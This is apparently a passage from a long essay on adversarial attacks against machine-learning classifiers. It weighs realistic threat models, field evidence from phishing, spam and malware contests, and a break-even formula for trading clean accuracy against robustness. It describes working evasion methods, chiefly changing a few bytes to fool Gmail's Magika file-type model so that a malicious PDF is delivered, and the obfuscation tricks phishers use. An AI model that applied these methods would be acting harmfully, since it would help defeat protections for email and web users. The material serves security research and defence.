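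The objection is weak for malware and phishing, where a tester can run the program or load the page. It is stronger for photographs, where people have to judge the content. It is strongest for the voice assistant, because nobody has worked out which sounds a listener would find innocent, and Gilmer and colleagues left that question to future work.

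## Whether real attackers use small perturbations

Researchers can define exactly what an attacker may submit and still be wrong to assume that real attackers keep their changes small or find them by optimisation. These assumptions are separate, because an attacker can use gradients to find a large change, and a phisher can slightly blur a logo without optimising anything. Gilmer and colleagues examined the attack scenarios in defence papers and asked whether someone with the same goal would bother with a small perturbation.

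### Stop signs, faces, licence plates and cheques

The most common example is a self-driving car that misses a stop sign because someone has altered it. Papers usually cited an experiment in which Evtimov and others put stickers on stop signs. The stickers were easy to see, and designing them took effort and expertise. Gilmer and colleagues pointed out that someone who wants a crash could put a bag over the sign, cover it with a picture of another sign or knock it over. These attacks require no knowledge of machine learning and work in any light and from any angle. Even without an attacker, cars have to cope with signs blown over by the wind and with road signs printed on pedestrians' shirts.

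In another story, an attacker tries to pass a checkpoint that admits only certain people by wearing glasses frames that Sharif and others designed to make a face-recognition system mistake the wearer for someone else. If a guard compares the attacker with the photograph the system matched, the glasses won't help, but a good prosthetic disguise would fool both the guard and the system. If the guard makes no such comparison, the attacker only has to avoid looking suspicious and has no reason to stay close to any starting image.

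Mikhailov and Trusov suggested that drivers might alter their licence plates so that traffic cameras misread them. But people can review the photographs, and anyone who gets a ticket by mistake can challenge it, so a misread plate mainly ensures that a person looks at the picture. A driver would do better with a retractable cover, fake mud or one of the clear sprays sold to overexpose photographs of the plate, all of which also defeat a human reviewer. Papernot and others imagined a cheque that a bank's machine reads as a larger amount than the amount written on it. A teller who looks at the cheque will see the mismatch and reverse the payment, whereas ordinary forgery leaves no mismatch to find.

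The argument is strongest for plates and cheques, where a person can check the machine's answer later. It is weaker for stop signs, because drivers will report a fallen sign and have it put back up, but a sign that misleads only cars might stay in place for weeks. Gilmer and colleagues accepted that subtlety can strengthen this attack. Still, protecting cars against subtle changes helps little if a bag over the sign has the same effect.

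### Tests on commercial cars

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) describes printed signs that consistently fooled a commercial car's sign recognition in real driving conditions. The researchers designed the signs without access to the car's model, and tailored the changes to speed-limit signs so that people would find the changes harder to notice. They described this as the first successful physical attack on a commercial classification system.

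*Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), a larger study, found that such attacks often fail on other products. Published attacks worked every time against some functions of some commercial systems, but overall success was much lower than expected. A likely reason is a common feature, which the paper calls spatial memorisation, that lets a car remember a sign it has already recognised.

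Suppose that a car gets ten independent looks at a stop sign as it approaches, and that an attack hides the sign in 90% of looks. If the car needs to recognise the sign only once, the attack has to work all ten times, and the chance of that is

$$0.9^{10} \approx 0.35$$

The same memory can help an attacker who wants the car to see a sign that isn't there. A fake sign that fools the model in 10% of images has a 65% chance of fooling it at least once in ten images, if the errors are independent. Readers can therefore learn little about the risk to the car from a model's error rate on single images without a description of the rest of the system.

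Evtimov, Cui and colleagues (2020) reached a similar view in *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World*, drawing on a study in which a team had full access to deployed products with millions of users. On video, physical adversarial objects came close to the attacker's goal in some frames and were far from it in others. Even with complete knowledge of the software and the model, the team rarely succeeded on the first attempt. Many of the weaknesses they found were in the code that combined the outputs of several models, so making each model more accurate wouldn't have removed them.

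Evtimov and colleagues agreed with the 2018 critique that the usual small perturbations are "not a significant concern for real-world deployments". They were still worried, because they thought cruder attacks were more likely and just as hard to stop. Their account is valuable evidence because few researchers get such access, but they didn't name the products or give success rates, so outsiders can't check it.

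### Phishing pages and spam

Apruzzese and colleagues looked for evidence of real attacks by criminals. They first searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of more than 1,600 reports of AI failures as of August 2022. A search for "evasion" found two reports, and a search for "adversarial machine learning" found six. Victims may not notice or report such attacks, so the researchers also examined the records of a security company that sells a phishing detector.

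The detector uses several image classifiers to judge whether a web page imitates a known company, for example by recognising its logo or a login form. It passes uncertain cases to a human analyst. The researchers took the 40 websites that phishers imitated most in July 2022. The detector had analysed hundreds of thousands of pages that month and marked 9,174 as uncertain. Two of the researchers looked through these for possible adversarial examples and stopped when they had found 100, after reviewing about 4,600 pages. Most of the rest were unlike anything in the detector's training data, such as pages with a company's new logo.

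The phishers used simple tricks on the 100 candidate pages, often more than one to a page. They restyled the company's name on 25 pages, blurred the logo on 23 and cropped images on 20. They left the company's name out of 16 pages and the logo out of 13. A few phishers misspelt words that the detector looks for, writing "Passwrd" for instance. Phishers have used some of these tricks for decades to stop software from reading text in images.

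Apruzzese and colleagues concluded that these tactics were unlikely to come from gradient computations, but said they couldn't be certain. They also examined only pages that the detector classified with low confidence. An optimised attack that worked well would make the detector classify the page as harmless with high confidence, so the page would never have reached an analyst. The study is therefore good evidence that simple tricks are common and partly effective, but weaker evidence that sophisticated attacks are rare.

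Apruzzese and colleagues' account of Facebook suggests why a spammer might not bother trying to evade the content classifier. The classifier is the last of four layers, after checks for automation, improper access to accounts and unusual activity. Most people who see a spam post don't buy anything, so a professional spammer has to post a great deal to make money, and the earlier layers check for this volume. A patient spammer who imitates an ordinary user is harder to catch, but each post still earns very little, so the researchers expected such attacks to be rare.

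The layers also share information. If an account looks slightly suspicious, Facebook can reduce the number of posts it may make without blocking it. Once the system judges a post to be malicious, a separate component decides whether to remove the content, ban the user, ask the user to prove they are human, or wait. A researcher who attacks only the content classifier ignores these other defenses. The classifier still matters for forbidden material such as nudity or hate speech, which ordinary users post by hand and in small amounts. This description of Facebook's system comes partly from a Meta employee and doesn't include figures for how much each layer stops.

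### What evasion cost in two contests

Contests show how skilled people attack a classifier when they have an incentive. In the 2021 phishing contest, entrants had to bring each page's phishing score below 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1, for all seven detectors. Submissions were unlimited, but the organisers broke ties by the number of queries. Checking all ten pages against the seven detectors takes 70 queries, so the winners' total of 320 would cover fewer than five full checks. The four teams that succeeded finished as follows.

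| Final rank | Queries | First submission | Last submission |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 320 | Day 31 | Day 42 |
| 2 | 343 | Day 31 | Day 41 |
| 3 | 608 | Day 5 | Day 12 |
| 4 | 9,982 | Day 17 | Day 42 |

The winners' attack used the fewest queries but took among the longest to complete. The winners, two scientists from the security company Kaspersky, finished on the last day, while the person in third place worked alone and finished in 12 days. The winners relied on expert knowledge of how web pages work. They had considered training a copy of the detectors to practise on, but the public leaderboard showed that this would take too many queries for them to stay competitive.

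The dates exaggerate the difference in effort, because they record when teams submitted pages rather than how many hours they worked, and the winners could wait to see what score they had to beat. The fourth-place team is a more useful comparison. It probably used an automated method that took little labour but nearly 10,000 queries. That method would be practical against a service that allows unlimited queries, but it would fail against Facebook's check for automation. How difficult an attack is therefore depends on the target, whose design determines whether queries or labour are scarce.

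In a 2020 malware contest, defenders submitted detectors, and attackers then had to get 50 malicious programs past them without breaking the programs. The winning defence, by Quiring and others, combined known malware signatures, a learned classifier and a check for attackers probing it. It stopped 77% of the submitted malware. But Ceschin and others, who won the attackers' round, got all 50 programs past every detector by hiding each one inside another program. They noted that they hadn't needed the more complex methods available.

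Winning a contest once is easier than making a living from attacks. In the 2022 exchange on Twitter, Berlin of Sophos bet that his company would block most published attacks within hours if criminals used them on a large scale, and that the criminals would then have to rewrite their tools. He offered no measurement, but he pointed out that criminals, unlike contestants, have to keep producing attacks that don't resemble one another.

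### How much access outsiders have

Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues studied opportunities for attack rather than actual attacks in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2024). In 2023 they surveyed 271 people who worked with AI in industry, asking what outsiders could see or change in their projects. They compared the answers with the assumptions behind six kinds of attack, including adversarial examples, tampering with training data and copying a model. All six were possible against some of the systems, but researchers often assumed more access than outsiders had.

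A white-box attack requires outsiders to be able to obtain the model and submit inputs to it, which they could do in 4.1% of cases. A black-box attack requires only that they can submit inputs, which was true in 34.6% of cases. Outsiders could usually make either very few queries or an unlimited number. In the survey, 36.5% of respondents allowed none, 15.5% allowed fewer than 100, and 15.6% set no limit. Only 4.8% allowed between 100 and 1,000 queries, the range that eight of eleven published black-box attacks needed.

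This mismatch is smaller than it looks, because an attack that needs 1,000 queries also works wherever the limit is higher. The higher categories together account for 24.1% of respondents, so the attacks in the literature are feasible against a substantial minority of these systems. The percentages are rough, because Grosse and colleagues recruited people through social media, online communities and personal contacts, and about a quarter didn't finish the questionnaire. The percentages also refer to access by the general public, and customers and employees may have more.

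Outsiders normally can't query a company's network intrusion detector. elShehaby and Matrawy (2026), in *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS*, called gradient-based attacks on these detectors impractical for this reason and because the features of network traffic constrain one another. They repeated the finding of Apruzzese and colleagues that nobody has concrete evidence of a real intruder using gradients, but added no field evidence of their own.

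The defence that elShehaby and Matrawy propose, a small network with few inputs, fits poorly with that conclusion. They tested it only against gradient-based attacks and credited part of its success to gradient masking. If real intruders don't use gradients, masking gradients won't stop them. The network does at least need little computation, and it detected ordinary attacks almost perfectly.

### A working attack on Gmail

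The research attacks suit some products much better, such as visual ad blockers, which advertisers can download and study. Gmail's malware filter provides stronger evidence. Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues attacked it with Google's permission in *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025).

Scanning every attachment with every malware detector would be too slow, so Gmail proceeds in stages:

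1. A fast scan looks for the signatures of known malware.
2. A set of programs identifies the type of file. One of them is Magika, a neural network that reads only 1,536 bytes, taken from the beginning, middle and end of the file.
3. Gmail sends the file to a scanner that specialises in that type, such as one for PDFs.

An attacker who fools Magika doesn't have to fool the PDF scanner, because the file goes to the wrong scanner. Gmail used the same Magika weights that Google had published, so anyone could have carried out a white-box attack. Nasr and colleagues used the gradient to choose which bytes to change, and changed only bytes that don't affect how the file works, such as those in comments. Across seven common formats, changing 13 bytes was enough to fool Magika in 90% of cases.

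For a full test, the researchers took a malicious PDF that popular antivirus programs didn't detect, altered it to fool Magika and other file-type checks, and removed ".pdf" from its name. Gmail delivered it to another account they controlled. They had to remove the extension because Gmail otherwise seemed to send the file straight to the PDF scanner. Some computers won't know how to open a file without the extension, which makes the attack less useful, but it opened normally on one version of Linux.

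Google has since deployed a defence that scrambles the bytes with a secret key before they reach the network, using one round of a standard encryption method. An attacker who trained 512 substitute models but didn't have the key succeeded only 20% of the time when changing 50 bytes.

This is the best evidence so far that an optimised attack can be a sensible choice against a real product, but it is weaker evidence that attackers need small perturbations. Nasr and colleagues acknowledged that malware authors have no reason to care whether they change 10 bytes or 1,000, and used the number of bytes changed as a rough measure of difficulty. They also found that changing a large number of bytes at random could fool even the defended model. They did not compare the labour their attack requires with the labour of disguising malware in the usual ways, so the test shows that the attack works but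 not that criminals would find it easier.

### Which organisations should worry

In *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2025), Raff, Benaroch and Farris advised most companies not to build robust models yet. For attacks that make a finished model err, they considered the threat realistic when the attacker has partial knowledge or can only send queries. They put the probability near zero when the attacker knows everything, because someone with that much access usually has a simpler option. For example, someone who can secretly alter a hospital's scans to change a diagnosis could edit the medical record instead.

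These probabilities are the researchers' own judgements, and the Gmail case shows how they can be wrong. Any attacker could have complete knowledge of Magika, because Google had made it freely available. Raff and colleagues allowed for a similar case, in which a company ships its model to users who can take it apart. Their example was the antivirus product Cylance. Outsiders reverse-engineered it and found pieces of text that they could add to malware to make Cylance classify it as harmless. Raff and colleagues thought that a more robust model was one of the few workable remedies.

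Raff and colleagues reviewed eight supposedly real-world cases, including Cylance. Academics had carried out several of the attacks in artificial conditions, and others were flaws that outsiders had reported to the company involved. Criminals fooled a model for money in only one case. They used stolen photographs and deepfakes to pass the face checks of a Chinese government tax system, and obtained $77 million with false invoices. No limit on pixel changes would have described that attack, and Raff and colleagues suggested fingerprints or in-person registration as a remedy.

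They made an exception for governments, banks and companies whose models go into other companies' products, since these face determined attackers or offer large rewards. Everyone else could begin with cheaper measures, such as restricting who may query the model, retraining it regularly and having people check a random sample of its decisions. Random checks would also help fill the largest gap in the evidence, which is that the phishing study missed any attacks that left the detector confident. If such attacks were common, a random sample of all the detector's decisions would include some.

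### AI agents and the price of expertise

Much of the case against worrying about optimised attacks is that skilled labour is expensive. Nasr and colleagues observed that people who write malware often lack the separate skills needed to make adversarial examples. An AI agent that can write and test code could supply those skills. It could also help produce varied attacks at scale, which Berlin considered the harder problem. But criminals might use such an agent to produce more of the simple tricks that already work, instead of optimising inputs against classifiers.

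Cheaper labour could still change which attack is most profitable. Suppose that getting past a filter is worth $5,000. A simple trick costs $500 in labour and works 30% of the time, while an optimised attack costs $10,000 in labour and works 90% of the time. On average, the trick makes $1,000 and the optimised attack loses $5,500. If agents cut both labour costs by 90%, the trick makes $1,450 and the optimised attack makes $3,500, even though the optimised attack still costs 20 times as much.

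That result assumes a single attempt. An attacker who can try five different tricks at $50 each, with independent chances of success, gets through 83% of the time and makes at least $3,900 on average, so the tricks are again more profitable. Cheap expertise therefore matters most where a service allows few attempts and the attacker can practise on a copy of the model. Raff and colleagues expected a shift in the same direction for another reason, warning that attacks on the model will eventually take the least effort as companies close off the easier routes.

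## When a loss of test accuracy is acceptable

The easiest way to attack a classifier is to submit ordinary, unmodified inputs until it gets one wrong. Gilmer and colleagues called this the test set attack and argued from it that a defence that lowers clean accuracy can make a system easier to attack. Goodfellow, a co-author, disagreed with part of the argument and explained why in the same paper.

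### Attacks with ordinary inputs

Every defence that Gilmer and colleagues surveyed made some errors on its test set, so an attacker can sometimes succeed against any of them just by submitting unaltered inputs, which is called the test set attack. They listed eleven papers whose defences increased test error. Suppose an undefended model has 95% clean accuracy and a defended one has 87%. If errors are independent, an attacker who submits ten unaltered inputs has a 40% chance of causing at least one error in the undefended model and a 75% chance in the defended one.

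The defended model can still be safer against some attackers. An attacker who may change an image may also leave it unchanged, so robust accuracy already includes the errors that the test set attack finds. If robust accuracy is 0% for the undefended model and 55% for the defended one, an attacker who can compute perturbations will do better against the undefended model. The loss of clean accuracy helps attackers who lack the skill or access to compute perturbations, such as the people who fooled the Not Hotdog app with a granola bar. The evidence on phishing and spam suggests that unskilled attacks are common.

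The 2018 paper concluded that "degrading test error should be assumed to make a system less secure," because designers rarely know what their attackers want or can do. An attacker about whom nothing is known should find a classifier easier to attack if it makes mistakes on a larger part of all possible inputs.

Gilmer and others gave this intuition some support in an earlier experiment on an artificial dataset. They proved that, on this dataset, even a tiny test error puts a mistake close to most inputs. The networks they trained were already almost as robust, in $l_2$ distance, as their test error allowed, so making them much more robust required making them more accurate. An attacker could reliably find mistakes even when the model erred on fewer than one input in 100 million.

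Gilmer and colleagues acknowledged that nobody had shown such a tight link for photographs. The link must be looser for $l_\infty$ perturbations of photographs, because adversarial training has greatly raised robust accuracy while lowering clean accuracy. The conclusion is therefore best treated as a default that authors can overturn with evidence.

A paper can justify a loss of test accuracy by separating the kinds of error. Someone posting forbidden images benefits only when the filter lets one through. Suppose that, in a test set of 10,000 images, a defence makes the filter block 900 more harmless images and let through 100 fewer forbidden ones. Clean accuracy falls by eight percentage points, but the attacker also gets fewer images through. If a paper reports only overall accuracy, readers can't tell this case from one in which all the extra errors are forbidden images that the filter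 missed.

### Goodfellow's dissent

Goodfellow objected to treating the volume of errors as a measure of security. In ordinary machine learning, he wrote, how often a model errs on inputs like those in the test set matters most. In security it also matters whether an attacker can easily find errors and repeat them, and whether many models share them, since an attacker can then develop an attack on one model and use it against another.

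His example was the fast gradient sign method, which, for a given bound, turns each image into exactly one altered image. Together these altered images take up no volume in the space of possible inputs, just as scattered points take up no area on a page. But an undefended model will very probably misclassify any one of them, and an attacker can produce each with a single calculation.

Suppose one spam filter misses 2% of spam, with no pattern to the misses. Another misses only 1%, but it also passes any message that contains a certain string of invisible characters. The second filter has the better test score. Once a spammer discovers the string, though, every spammer can put it in every message.

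Goodfellow's criteria don't always favour a defence against perturbations. An attacker who can keep trying without penalty can easily find ordinary errors, and some are easy to repeat. For example, a troll who discovers that a site's filter misses a particular offensive picture can post it again from another account.

The two positions differ mainly on what to do when little is known about the attacker. In that case, the main text recommends using test error. Goodfellow wanted designers to estimate the conditions in which the model will work, including how often an attacker will be present. He wrote that it is usually "unrealistically optimistic" to assume that there is never an attacker and "unrealistically pessimistic" to assume that there always is one. His approach is more useful to designers because it lets them weigh robustness against accuracy, but it depends on an estimate that few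 papers provide.

### The break-even attack rate

Let $q$ be the share of inputs that come from attackers who follow the paper's threat model. Write $a_0$ and $a_1$ for the clean accuracy of the undefended and defended models, and $r_0$ and $r_1$ for their robust accuracy. The models' overall accuracies are then

$$(1-q)\,a_0 + q\,r_0 \qquad\text{and}\qquad (1-q)\,a_1 + q\,r_1$$

The defended model does better when its gain on attacked inputs, $q(r_1-r_0)$, is larger than its loss on ordinary ones, $(1-q)(a_0-a_1)$. Solving for $q$ gives the break-even rate:

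$$q > \frac{a_0-a_1}{(a_0-a_1)+(r_1-r_0)}$$

In the example above, the defense lowers clean accuracy from 95% to 87% and raises robust accuracy from 0% to 55%. The break-even rate is $8/(8+55)$, or about 12.7%. If attackers send 10% of the inputs, the undefended model gets 85.5% of all inputs right and the defended one gets 83.8%. If they send 20%, the figures are 76.0% and 80.6%.

Errors seldom cost the same. If an error on an attacked input costs $k$ times as much as an error on an ordinary one, the gain counts $k$ times:

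$$q > \frac{a_0-a_1}{(a_0-a_1)+k\,(r_1-r_0)}$$

With $k=10$, the break-even rate in the example falls to $8/(8+550)$, or about 1.4%. If an ordinary error is instead ten times as harmful as an adversarial one, as it might be when a filter discards a customer's order, the rate rises to 59%. Designers of spam filters have long built such differences into training. Carlini and colleagues require authors to report clean accuracy, and add that *any* loss of it may be unacceptable if attacks are very unlikely and the errors they cause do little harm.

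The formula suits a site on which every forbidden picture does separate harm, but not a camera that a burglar needs to fool only once. If the burglar can present ten different altered images to the defended model, and its errors are independent, the chance that the model classifies all ten correctly is $0.55^{10}$, or about 0.25%. The defence then provides almost no protection, while ordinary users still face the extra errors.

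The attack rate can also change once the defence is in place. Some attackers may give up, while others may switch to changes outside the bound. Those who switch no longer count towards $q$, because $r_1$ does not measure how the model handles such inputs.

### Adversarial logit pairing

The 2018 critique includes a published example of this calculation. *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow, 2018) proposed a defence that builds on adversarial training. Logit pairing penalises the network when its logits (the raw scores it gives each label) differ between an image and the altered version, in the hope that it will learn to rely on features the perturbation doesn't affect.

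Kannan and colleagues tested logit pairing on ImageNet against an attacker who could change each pixel by up to 16 steps out of 255 and had to make the network predict one particular wrong label. A normally trained network had a robust accuracy of 0.7%. Training on a mixture of clean and attacked images raised it to 3.9%, and adding logit pairing raised it to 27.9%. Clean accuracy dipped to 72%, but they believed the gain in robustness outweighed this loss.

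A graph in the critique, credited to that paper, quantified this belief by showing that a designer should prefer logit pairing to no defence only if attackers who follow the stated threat model are present at least 7.1% of the time. Logit pairing raised robust accuracy by 27.2 points, so this threshold implies that it lowered clean accuracy by about 2.1 points. The mixture without logit pairing was more accurate than logit pairing on clean images and more robust than no defence, but at every attack rate one of those two options did better.

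*Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing* (Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye, 2018), published in the same month as the critique, reported that the attack behind the 27.9% figure had stopped too early. Raising the number of steps in the designers' evaluation code from 20 to 100 lowered accuracy significantly. Under the paper's own version of the attack, which ran for up to 1,000 steps, accuracy fell to 0.6%, and to 0.1% when any wrong label counted as a success. Logit pairing had made errors slower to find, but it had not reduced their number. An ordinary network also scored roughly 0% under these attacks.

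If the loss of clean accuracy is still 2.1 points but the gain under attack is only 0.6, the share of traffic that must be hostile for the defense to break even rises from 7.1% to about 78%. With a gain of 0.1 points, it is about 95%. Hardly any service receives that much hostile traffic. These figures are only a rough guide because they combine results from different models. Kannan and colleagues accepted Engstrom and colleagues' finding but told them that the published results came from unreleased models.

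A second re-evaluation was more favorable to logit pairing. In *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018) pointed out that the first had examined only one ImageNet model, trained on clean images, whereas the designers mainly recommended combining logit pairing with adversarial training. Mosbach and colleagues trained several versions on Tiny ImageNet, a smaller dataset derived from ImageNet, and attacked each image from 100 random starting points with 400 steps each. The last column below shows the formula applied to their results.

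| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Break-even rate against ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 53.0% | 0.4% | – |
| Half the images attacked | 46.3% | 9.4% | 43% |
| Half attacked, with logit pairing | 45.2% | 13.5% | 37% |
| All images attacked | 41.2% | 16.3% | 43% |
| All attacked, with logit pairing | 37.0% | 16.5% | 50% |

Logit pairing was worthwhile when half the training images were attacked, since it lowered clean accuracy by 1.1 points and raised robust accuracy by 4.1. When all of them were attacked, it lowered clean accuracy by 4.2 points and raised robust accuracy by 0.2. Mosbach and colleagues weren't sure that even these gains were real, because logit pairing might just have made errors harder for their attack to find. They used different images and networks from the original paper, so 37% isn't a corrected version of the 7.1%. But no version that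 gave up clean accuracy for robustness came close to a threshold that low.

The break-even rate depends heavily on the strength of the attack. Against a weaker attack with ten steps and one starting point, the half-and-half version with logit pairing would have broken even at 26% instead of 37%. An undefended network usually scores close to zero under attack already, so a stronger attack can only reduce the defence's advantage. A break-even rate based on a paper's own attacks is therefore best treated as a minimum.

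### The trade-off in 2026

Defenses reduce clean accuracy much less than they did in 2018, at least on CIFAR-10. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tests more than 120 models with AutoAttack, and its maintainers publish a lower robust accuracy for a model if somebody finds a stronger attack. The table shows four entries from its list for $l_\infty$ perturbations of up to $8/255$, as of April 2026, with break-even rates calculated from them.

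| Model | Clean accuracy | Best known robust accuracy | Break-even rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.78% | 0.0% | – |
| Adversarial training by Mądry and colleagues | 87.14% | 44.04% | 14.8% |
| Highest-ranked model | 93.68% | 73.71% | 1.5% |
| MixedNUTS, which combines an accurate and a robust network | 95.19% | 69.71% | None: better on both measures |

The highest-ranked model is only 1.1 points less accurate on clean images than a model trained in the ordinary way. For a designer choosing between models, this difference matters more than the 20-point drop in the model's accuracy between clean images and images under attack. If these figures applied to a real product, an attack rate of 1.5% would justify the defence even if all errors were equally harmful.

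That comparison favours the defences, because the ordinary network is much smaller than the winner and was trained with far fewer resources. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained the winning model on 300 million artificial images in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. They put the best clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 at about 100%. Against an undefended model with 100% accuracy, the winner's break-even rate would be 7.9%. For a fair figure, an author should give the undefended model the same data and computing budget as the defended one.

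Adversarial training has a separate drawback in the extra computation it needs. Bartoldson and colleagues calculated that the usual form of it on CIFAR-10 requires about nine times as much computation per training step as standard training. They extrapolated from many training runs to predict that robust accuracy would level off near 90%, and that reaching human performance would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations. That would take 25,000 of the leading graphics processors of the time around 3,000 years.

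They also found in a small study that people did not give the original label for about 10% of the attacked images, because the perturbation had changed the picture so much that the label no longer fitted. Some of the winner's measured errors are therefore not mistakes that a defence should prevent, and nobody should expect 100% accuracy. This weakens the assumption that a bound of 8 always leaves the correct label unchanged, though it would barely alter the break-even rate.

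The trade-off is much worse on harder images. On the RobustBench list for CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the most robust model scores 75.22% on clean images and 42.66% under attack. A combined model scores 83.08% and 41.80%. The most robust model is less than a point better under attack and almost eight points worse on clean images, so a designer should choose it only if attackers send more than 90% of the inputs. The combined model has to run two networks, which may be too slow or expensive for some products. A paper that gives up eight points of clean accuracy in 2026 should still explain why a combined model wouldn't have been better.

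### Arguing for a loss in a particular application

Gilmer and colleagues wanted authors to state which inputs they expect a system to receive and how much each kind of error matters. For a security paper, that means describing ordinary users, attackers who follow the threat model and attackers who don't. The last group includes anyone who tries the test set attack. A defence that lowers clean accuracy may fail against them more often, and each of those failures is a successful attack, which matters more than an error on an ordinary user's input.

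Suppose a website receives a million pictures a day, of which 10,000 are banned pictures from people trying to get past its filter. Wrongly blocking a harmless picture costs the site $0.10, and missing a banned one costs $5. As in the earlier example, the defence lowers accuracy from 95% to 87% on all unaltered pictures and raises it from 0% to 55% on altered ones. Whether the defence saves the site money depends on how many attackers alter their pictures and on what happens to the pictures the filter misses.

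| Situation | Daily cost of extra errors on harmless pictures | Daily cost of extra misses on unaltered banned pictures | Daily saving on altered banned pictures | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 of the 10,000 are altered | $7,920 | $3,200 | $5,500 | Loss of $5,620 |
| 5,000 are altered | $7,920 | $2,000 | $13,750 | Gain of $3,830 |
| 5,000 are altered, and user reports halve the cost of each miss | $7,920 | $1,000 | $6,875 | Loss of $2,045 |

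A paper proposing this defence would need evidence about the share of pictures that are altered, because that share determines whether the loss of accuracy is acceptable. Such evidence is scarce. The phishing study by Apruzzese and colleagues implies a rate of roughly 2%, but only among pages that the detector was unsure about. Authors who can't estimate an attack rate can still publish the break-even rate under several assumptions about costs, so that operators of real systems can compare it with their own records.

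Some defences refuse to classify inputs that look suspicious, and those refusals should be counted when weighing the loss of accuracy. Carlini and colleagues recommended showing how clean accuracy changes as the threshold for refusing becomes stricter. They noted that some applications can refuse any noisy input, while others must still handle ordinary noise. A refusal might cause a short delay on a photo site while a person looks at the picture, but it might make a car brake without a reason.

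A loss of accuracy can be harder to justify when other safeguards already reduce the harm that a more robust classifier would prevent (last row of the table). Apple's face unlock, for instance, checks a depth map and a heat map of the face as well as a photograph, so fooling the part that reads the photograph may not be enough. Companies often use malware classifiers on the assumption that a determined attacker can fool them, for example to sort files for human analysts. In that use, an occasional evasion may matter less than frequent sorting errors.

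Self-driving cars make a weaker case for small-perturbation robustness than their popularity as an example suggests. Gilmer and colleagues doubted that anyone should want a stop-sign classifier that resists tiny changes but does worse on unaltered signs. A car will pass vast numbers of ordinary signs for every subtly altered one. An adversarial error could do enormous harm, which is a reason to accept some loss of accuracy. But whatever lets the car cope with fallen or missing signs also limits the harm from a sign it misreads.

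## How far published papers follow the recommendations

No one appears to have checked published papers against the full set of 2018 recommendations. The closest work is a survey by Apruzzese and colleagues of papers from four leading security conferences (ACM CCS, IEEE S&P, NDSS and USENIX Security) in 2019, 2020 and 2021, the first three years after the critique. The conferences published 1,549 papers in that time. The researchers found 131 that looked relevant and kept the 88 that dealt with attacks on machine learning or defences against them. Two of the researchers independently read each paper and answered the same 12 questions about it, then compared their answers.

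About half of the 88 papers studied inputs designed to make a trained model err. The others studied tampering with training data, copying a model, or working out whether a particular record was in the training data. The survey's percentages therefore cover more than research on adversarial examples.

### Experiments on real systems

The 2018 critique recommends that authors motivate their definition of an adversarial example with at least one real system, and ideally secure such a system. Apruzzese and colleagues found that 20% of the 88 papers included experiments on a real system. This count is generous because it includes very popular models with practical uses, such as the object detector YOLO, as well as commercial products. Nearly 80% of the papers tested a single model without any of the components that would surround it in a product.

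Almost all of the experiments on real systems were attacks. In the survey's paper-by-paper table, only one of the 24 defence papers has an entry for a real system. Its authors, Eisenhofer and others, tried to make a speech recogniser with public code harder to attack. Only 12 of the 24 defence papers concern attacks on a finished model, and one of those, *HopSkipJumpAttack*, is probably in the wrong column, since its title names an attack. By 2021, then, researchers publishing at these conferences had done very little of the hoped-for work on securing real systems.

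The figures are weaker evidence of how often papers meet the more modest request, because Apruzzese and colleagues didn't record how many papers justified their assumptions by describing a believable attack. An author could satisfy the critique by describing such an attack on a spam filter and then testing a defence on a public dataset, without any experiment on a product.

Images appeared in 63% of the surveyed papers, while only 5% considered malware, phishing or network intrusion, where attackers certainly exist. The share using images fell from over 75% in 2019 to 50% in 2021, as more researchers turned to audio and to newer subjects such as games.

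The survey also found that 89% of the papers studied only deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers. Commercial systems also use simpler models, including decision trees, which have no gradient for an attacker to follow. Gradient-based attacks and the defences designed to stop them may not work on such models. One of the surveyed malware papers got its best results in most experiments from a random forest, which combines many decision trees.

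Apruzzese and colleagues stressed that each paper is correct on its own. A researcher can reasonably choose to study a neural network that classifies photographs, but when most researchers make the same choice, they leave other systems unexamined.

### What "white-box" means

Authors who define an adversarial example also have to say what the attacker knows and can do. Apruzzese and colleagues found "a remarkable lack of clarity" on this point. They asked four questions about each paper's attacker but chose not to total the answers, because every paper described a different situation.

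Papers use the term "white-box" inconsistently. Co and others used it for an attacker who knows the model's design, parameters and training data. Shan and others used it for an attacker who knows the model but has no access to the training data. Hui and others called nearly the same attacker "gray-box".

The meaning of "black-box" varies even more. Co's black-box attacker knows nothing about the model and has no similar data to learn from. In Suya and others' paper, the black-box attacker can query the model and already has other models trained for the same task. They also wrote, in a single sentence, that this attacker has no access to the target model and has API access to it, presumably meaning that the attacker can send inputs but can't see the model's internals.

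These differences can mislead readers who compare results. Suppose one defence has a robust accuracy of 60% against Shan's white-box attacker, and another has 50% against Co's. The first looks better, but Co's attacker also has the training data, which may make its attacks stronger. The ranking could reverse if both defences faced the same attacker.

Apruzzese and colleagues picked these cases as illustrations, so the cases show that the confusion occurs in papers at leading conferences, but not how common it is. Defence papers were more consistent in that most assumed an attacker with perfect knowledge, as the 2019 checklist by Carlini and colleagues recommends.

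### Starting points and lost accuracy

The survey's 12 questions omit two of the recommendations, one about the input from which an attacker starts and one about explaining why an application can tolerate a loss of accuracy. No later audit appears to have counted how many papers follow either one.

The closest available figures concern costs. Apruzzese and colleagues found that 57% of the papers measured some kind of cost and 27% never mentioned economics, which leaves about 16% that mentioned costs without measuring any. The share that measured costs rose from under 30% in 2019 to over 60% in the next two years.

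"Cost" here includes more than money. For attacks it usually meant the number of queries, and only a few papers gave a price. Lovisotto and others fooled object detectors by shining light from commercial projectors, some of which sell for a few hundred dollars. Two other teams worked out that the queries for their attacks on commercial services would cost only a few dollars.

Defence papers typically measured overhead, which in this survey means the performance a system loses when it adopts the defence. Readers need that figure, but it doesn't show whether an application can tolerate the loss.

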